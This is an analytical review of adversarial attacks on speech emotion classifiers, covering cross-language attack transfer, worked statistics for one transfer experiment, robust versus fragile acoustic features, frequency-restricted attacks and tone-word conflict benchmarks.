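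Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025), in *More Similar than Dissimilar*, identify disagreement between annotators as one reason speech emotion models do worse on new datasets. IEMOCAP has six annotators and MSP-Improv has 1,496, so a model can learn one group's judgements and then seem wrong by another's. For each annotator of a new corpus, their method finds the most similar annotator in a large podcast corpus and uses the model of that person's ratings. It did better than the alternatives that required no retraining, but it needs some labelled recordings from the new corpus. Their scores measure how well predictions of energy and positivity agreed with people's ratings, so they can't be converted into accuracy on labels such as anger and fear.

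The loss of clean accuracy matters most if the attacked recordings come from the surrogate's language, as in Kreuk and colleagues' test. Suppose the Italian classifier labels 150 of the 454 German recordings correctly before the attack (the 150 is invented). Random guessing among six emotions would get one in six right. If the classifier recognises some recordings and guesses the rest, it recognises about 89 and gets another 61 right by luck. Almost any disturbance could change those 61 labels, so the attack's success rate would look too high even if it counted only recordings that were labelled correctly before the attack.

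It is better to use recordings in the target's language. This is also the realistic case, since someone attacking an Italian call centre would alter Italian calls. The target then performs normally on clean speech, and researchers can measure success on the recordings it labelled correctly. The same recordings are used for every surrogate in a column.

Here the surrogate is the model working with unfamiliar speech. If a German classifier can't recognise emotion in Italian, its gradients may be useless to the attacker, and the attack will then fail even if the two models share a weakness. Studies should therefore report the surrogate's clean accuracy on the Italian recordings with each result. It would also help to report attack success separately for the recordings that the surrogate labelled correctly.

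### One cell worked through

In one cell, for example, a German surrogate attacks an Italian target on Italian speech. EMOVO has 504 recordings with the six shared emotions, 84 from each of six actors. All the other numbers in this example are invented. The target labels 60 of each actor's recordings correctly before the attack.

| Actor | Correct before | Changed by attack | Changed by noise | Difference |
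|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 9 | 6 | 5 points |
| 2 | 60 | 24 | 6 | 30 points |
| 3 | 60 | 12 | 6 | 10 points |
| 4 | 60 | 21 | 6 | 25 points |
| 5 | 60 | 6 | 6 | 0 points |
| 6 | 60 | 18 | 6 | 20 points |
| All | 360 | 90 | 36 | 15 points |

The attack success rate is 90 out of 360, or 25%. Noise accounts for 10 percentage points of that, and the other 15 need the German model's gradients. Suppose that using a second Italian model as the surrogate changes 162 labels, or 45%. That is 35 points more than noise, so the German surrogate's gain over noise is 15/35, or 43%, of the Italian one's.

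If the 360 recordings were independent, the 95% interval for the 15-point difference would be about 10 to 20 points. But the attack did nothing beyond noise to actor 5 and a great deal to actor 2. The standard deviation of the six differences is 11.8 points, which gives an interval of

15 ± 2.57 × 11.8/√6 = 15 ± 12.4 points,

or roughly 3 to 27. (The 2.57 replaces the usual 1.96 because there are only six actors.) The attack probably transfers, but the true effect could be very small or nearly double the estimate. More recordings of the same six people would do little to narrow the interval. With 24 actors who varied as much, the number in RAVDESS, it would shrink to about 5 points on either side.

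## What accuracy under attack reveals about the acoustic features models use

People judge the emotion in a voice by its pitch, loudness, tempo and quality (whether it sounds breathy or harsh, for instance). An attack can change a classifier's label while listeners still hear the original emotion. In Gong and Poellabauer's 2017 listening test, listeners identified the emotion correctly in every attacked recording they heard. The classifier may have used some fragile detail instead of the cues people use, but accuracy under attack is weak evidence of this. If an attack lowers the accuracy of a German and an Italian classifier equally, they may use similar details, but the equal drop is almost no evidence that they do.

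### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

The best support for both inferences comes from research on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that really do predict the label but are easy for an attacker to reverse.

In their account, a feature f is any number that a classifier could compute from the input, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst allowed change δ for every input:

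average of [min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose loudness averages +0.8 for angry clips and −0.8 for sad ones, while a faint pattern in the spectrogram averages +0.2 and −0.2. If an attacker can move either feature by 0.3, loudness in a typical angry clip falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and still indicates anger, but the faint pattern falls from 0.2 to −0.1 and now indicates sadness. Ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for using the faint pattern, because the pattern improves accuracy on unaltered clips. An attacker who could move loudness by 0.9 would reverse it too, so whether a feature is fragile depends on how far the attacker can move it.

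Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog to a person but carry the label "cat". They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on unaltered ones with their true labels. With wrong labels chosen at random, the new network was 63.3% accurate, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. With wrong labels chosen by a fixed rule, so that every dog was labelled a cat, it was 43.7% accurate, still well above the 10% expected from guessing. Under the fixed rule, anything the network learned from the visible dog would lead it to call real dogs cats, so the accuracy must have come from the small alterations.

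They also trained five network designs on the images relabelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks, which suggests that attacks transfer when networks learn the same fragile patterns.

The account doesn't cover every case, even for images. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't transfer and can't be used to train a new network to classify. A successful attack therefore doesn't prove that the classifier was using a predictive pattern.

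The same experiment would work for speech. Researchers could alter German clips until a German classifier misclassified the emotion in each one, relabel the clips by a fixed rule, and train a new network on them. If this network recognised emotion in unaltered German speech from new actors, the alterations would contain patterns that predict emotion. Testing the network on unaltered Italian speech would show whether those patterns also predict emotion in Italian.

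### A classifier can use loudness and still break

The few-pixel attack cut English accuracy from 91.1% to 32.2% by changing at most ten of 33,408 cells. No listener would judge a speaker's emotion from ten cells, but this result doesn't establish the first inference. It shows only that large spikes in those cells can override the cues the classifier normally uses, which may be cues that people use too. For example, if a classifier relied only on pitch, and estimated it from the strongest low-frequency band, a spike in the wrong band would give it the wrong pitch and perhaps the wrong emotion.

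Non-robust and robust features may also rely on the same underlying patterns, as *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues they do in image networks.

A large number of inputs can also make a classifier vulnerable, whichever cue it uses. Suppose that clips of the same emotion vary independently in each of n cells, with a standard deviation of 1. A linear classifier gives every cell a weight of the same size and mislabels 1% of clips. The average clip's score is then 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary. Shifting every cell by ε in the worst direction moves the score by ε√n standard deviations, so the attacker needs

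ε = 2.33/√n.

ε falls from 0.23 with 100 cells to 0.013 with 33,408 cells, a factor of about 18, although the classifier is just as accurate. This holds whatever the signs of the weights. If they are all positive, the classifier measures only overall loudness, and making the clip very slightly louder or quieter fools it.

Neighbouring cells in real spectrograms rise and fall together, so an attacker would need a larger change than this. If all the cells varied identically, ε would be 2.33 regardless of their number. Input size is only part of the explanation. Ilyas and colleagues also made a version of CIFAR-10 that kept mainly the features used by a robust network. An ordinary network trained on it became much more robust, even with the same number of inputs.

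### Equal vulnerability and shared cues

The second inference fails even in the linear example, where two classifiers can lose the same amount of accuracy when the attack is re-run on each, even though their weights agree in sign no more often than chance. The inference is weaker still when an attack leaves almost no clips correctly labelled. Under JSMA, accuracy fell to between 1.3% and 2.2% in the three languages, which is too low to show a difference between the models.

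Training on one corpus and testing on another, without any attack, is a more direct test of whether the two share cues. Upadhyay, Salman and colleagues (2024), in *Mouth Articulation-Based Anchoring for Improved Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition*, did this with two English corpora and four emotions. After training on CREMA-D, their best method recognised 57.4% of emotions in MSP-Improv, averaged across the classes, compared with 62.1% for a model trained on MSP-Improv itself. In the other direction, the figures were 53.8% and 66.4%. Much of what the models learned therefore carried over, though the method used mouth movements from the videos to help align the two corpora.

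In *When Tone and Words Disagree*, Huang, Lv and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on EmoDB (German) and EMOVO (Italian), the same corpora used in the 2024 comparison. They trained emotion classifiers mostly on English and Chinese speech and tested them on both corpora without further training. Random guessing among the seven emotions would give about 14% accuracy.

| Pre-trained model | German (EmoDB) | Italian (EMOVO) |
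|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 53.0% | 29.1% |
| WavLM | 64.2% | 30.7% |
| Whisper | 68.8% | 43.1% |

The cues these classifiers learned worked much better in German than in Italian. Facchinetti and colleagues tested different models, and BIM fooled both their German and Italian models on at least 91% of the clips that each had labelled correctly. The contrast shows that similar vulnerability can hide a large difference in how well the cues work. The gap between German and Italian may have little to do with language, because the German test used the version of EmoDB without the ambiguous recordings.

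### Changing only the most important frequencies

To find out which features a model uses, researchers can restrict what the attack may change. They could allow changes only below 500 Hz, then only above 4,000 Hz, or only during vowels, using the same perturbation strength each time. They could also use an attribution map, which ranks parts of the input by importance, and attack only the highest-ranked parts.

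Kelly and Chockler (2026) combine these two tests in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*. Their tool, FreqReX, splits a recording into its component frequencies, removes different combinations and checks whether the label changes. It scores each frequency at approximately 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest set of frequencies that includes it and is enough by itself to produce the original label. The attack then changes the strength of the highest-scoring frequency, adds the next one if the label hasn't changed, and stops after 1,000 frequencies.

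They tested three emotion classifiers on sung clips from RAVDESS, using only clips that the classifiers had labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Labels changed | Successful attacks that needed one frequency | Successful attacks that needed at most five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 99% | 9% | 20% |
| DistilHuBERT | 75% | 35% | 55% |
| Wav2vec 2.0 | 99% | 79% | 91% |

The paper's abstract describes the one-frequency figures as shares of all clips, but the text describes them as shares of successful attacks. The text must be right, because one music classifier has a five-frequency figure of 69% and an overall success rate of 55%.

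Attacks on the Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 classifiers had similar overall success rates, but changing a single frequency was enough in 79% of the successful attacks on wav2vec 2.0 and only 9% of those on Whisper. The two classifiers therefore respond very differently to frequency changes, even though they label the same emotions in the same recordings.

Changing one frequency across a whole clip is like adding or removing a steady hum. Kelly and Chockler also restricted the changes to short time windows, starting where the chosen frequencies were strongest. The success rates hardly changed, at 99%, 76% and 99%. In one example, a brief change about 1.6 seconds into a clip switched the classifier's label from "calm" to "sad". Saving the clip as an ordinary audio file removes many of these changes, because the format rounds the values.

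The main paper doesn't report what happens when the attack changes the same number of randomly chosen frequencies, so it isn't clear how much the ranking contributed. This control would matter more if the ranking were based on gradients, because it would then tend to agree with a gradient attack, which uses the same information. FreqReX avoids this problem because it ranks frequencies by removing them.

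Kelly and Chockler's results on music are better evidence of which features classifiers use than any attack success rate. For each clip, they extracted a minimal set of frequencies that a classifier still labelled correctly. They added together the minimal signals from all 99 correctly labelled classical pieces. Three of five classifiers labelled the mixture classical, although it doesn't sound like music of any genre. A similar test for emotion would combine the minimal signals from many sad clips and ask listeners whether the result sounded sad.

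### Where an unrestricted attack puts its energy

Letting an attack change any part of the signal and then looking at where the changes fall is easier than restricting the attack, but the result is harder to interpret. *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* (2020) trained a generator against a network that identifies speakers. The perturbation covered all frequencies but was much stronger between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz, which the paper interprets as a sign that high frequencies strongly affect the recogniser. But the training also rewarded the generator for preserving speech quality, so it may have used that band because changes there damage the speech less. Restricting the attack to 7,000–8,000 Hz, and then to all other frequencies, would separate the two explanations.

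Gong and Poellabauer's perturbation also covered a broad range of frequencies, and they concluded that simple filtering would not easily remove it. But FGSM changes every value of the waveform by the same amount, so some of that breadth comes from the attack method rather than the classifier.

JSMA is more informative because it changes only the cells it ranks highest. Anyone who reruns Facchinetti and colleagues' public code could count how often JSMA selects each Mel band in each language. If it selected the same bands most often in German and Italian, that would be better evidence of shared cues than the nearly identical accuracies.

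### Measuring the voice before and after

Another test is to measure pitch, loudness and formants (the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another) before and after an attack. If the label changes but none of these features changes enough for listeners to notice, the classifier must also be sensitive to something else, though it might still use pitch most of the time. If the clip becomes noticeably quieter, as Facchinetti and colleagues say of their attacked clips, the classifier may have been responding to loudness.

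The input can limit which cues a classifier uses. The 23-millisecond windows in the 2024 comparison hold only two or three cycles of a typical man's voice, too few to separate its harmonics clearly, so pitch was probably blurred in the men's spectrograms before any attack. Training may have further weakened pitch and tempo as cues, because the copies with altered pitch or tempo kept the original label. The models for all three languages were trained this way, so any similarity between them could come from the training method rather than from how speakers express emotion.

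A classifier built on pitch measurements might withstand an attack even if pitch is easy to change. *Pitch Imperfect* (2025) describes a fake-speech detector that uses pitch and other features of intonation. Its pitch-tracking algorithm isn't differentiable, which the paper argues makes the detector less susceptible to simple attacks. Such an attack may therefore fail because the attacker has no gradient to follow.

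### Changing pitch and tempo alone

An attack could instead change only pitch and tempo, leaving the finer detail as intact as possible. Soumik, Mithsara and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Exploring Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses* as a way for people to hide their emotions from software. They edited clips from RAVDESS, CREMA-D and TESS with a phone app, then tested a convolutional network that was 97% accurate on unaltered speech.

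They conclude that the network consistently failed on the edited clips, but they report no overall accuracy, only clip-by-clip results for five speakers. Their five tables of randomly chosen edits add up to the following totals.

| Edit | Clips | Still labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch only | 52 | 22 (42%) |
| Tempo only | 53 | 11 (21%) |
| Both | 55 | 9 (16%) |

Tempo changes did more damage than pitch changes, which might mean that the network depended more on timing. But the edits weren't matched in size. Pitch moved by about 6 to 11 steps (presumably semitones), and tempo ranged from about 60% to 143% of the original. The tables also contain at least one apparent copying error. One actor's six results for happy clips are repeated for his neutral clips, with the same edits and answers from both the network and GPT-4o, which the study also tested.

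The more basic problem is that these edits can change the emotion people hear. Soumik and colleagues note that changing pitch and tempo can turn a happy tone into an angry one. A sad recording played 40% faster may no longer sound sad, so a classifier that stops labeling it sad may be right. Listeners would have to relabel the edited clips before anyone could count the network's answers as errors.

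### Words or tone

A classifier may also use what the speaker says. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that the words alone can predict emotion about as well as acoustic models, and sometimes better. The German, Italian and English classifiers in the 2024 comparison couldn't have relied on the words, because the actors in their datasets spoke the same sentences in every emotion. Classifiers trained on IEMOCAP could, so an attack on one of them might work by garbling the words.

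Huang and colleagues built a test called CASE (Conflict in Acoustic-Semantic Emotion) with 378 synthetic clips in which the tone contradicts the words, such as a congratulation in a resentful voice. Twelve people checked that the tone came through clearly, and each clip's correct label is the emotion of its tone.

| Model | RAVDESS | CASE | Italian (EMOVO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 70.0% | 32.9% | 29.1% |
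| Emotion2vec | 70.1% | 31.5% | 33.5% |
| Whisper | 62.3% | 47.3% | 43.1% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 76.6% | 59.4% | 40.0% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores on CASE to the conflict between words and tone. But HuBERT scored even lower on the Italian corpus, where the words can't favour one emotion over another, so the move to unfamiliar recordings could explain most of its drop on CASE. Huang and colleagues also expected the words to easily mislead encoders trained for speech recognition, such as Whisper's, yet Whisper scored 14 points higher than HuBERT on CASE.

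Their own model provides better evidence that the conflict matters. It combines Whisper's encoder with a second encoder that represents sound in a form designed for generating speech. The combined model was 12 points more accurate than Whisper alone on CASE but 3 points less accurate on the Italian corpus, so the extra acoustic information helped specifically with the conflicting clips. It may also have helped because those clips are synthetic and the second encoder comes from speech-generation research.

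*Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) makes the same criticism of audio language models such as Qwen2-Audio, arguing that their encoders favour meaning over tone. Accuracy alone can't show how strongly a model favours meaning. A classifier that always followed the words would score close to zero on CASE, so HuBERT, at 32.9%, must have made some use of tone. The emotions it chose when it was wrong would help show whether the words misled it. If its errors were spread evenly over the six wrong labels, it would pick the emotion of the words in about 11% of all clips, and a much higher share would mean that the words were misleading it.
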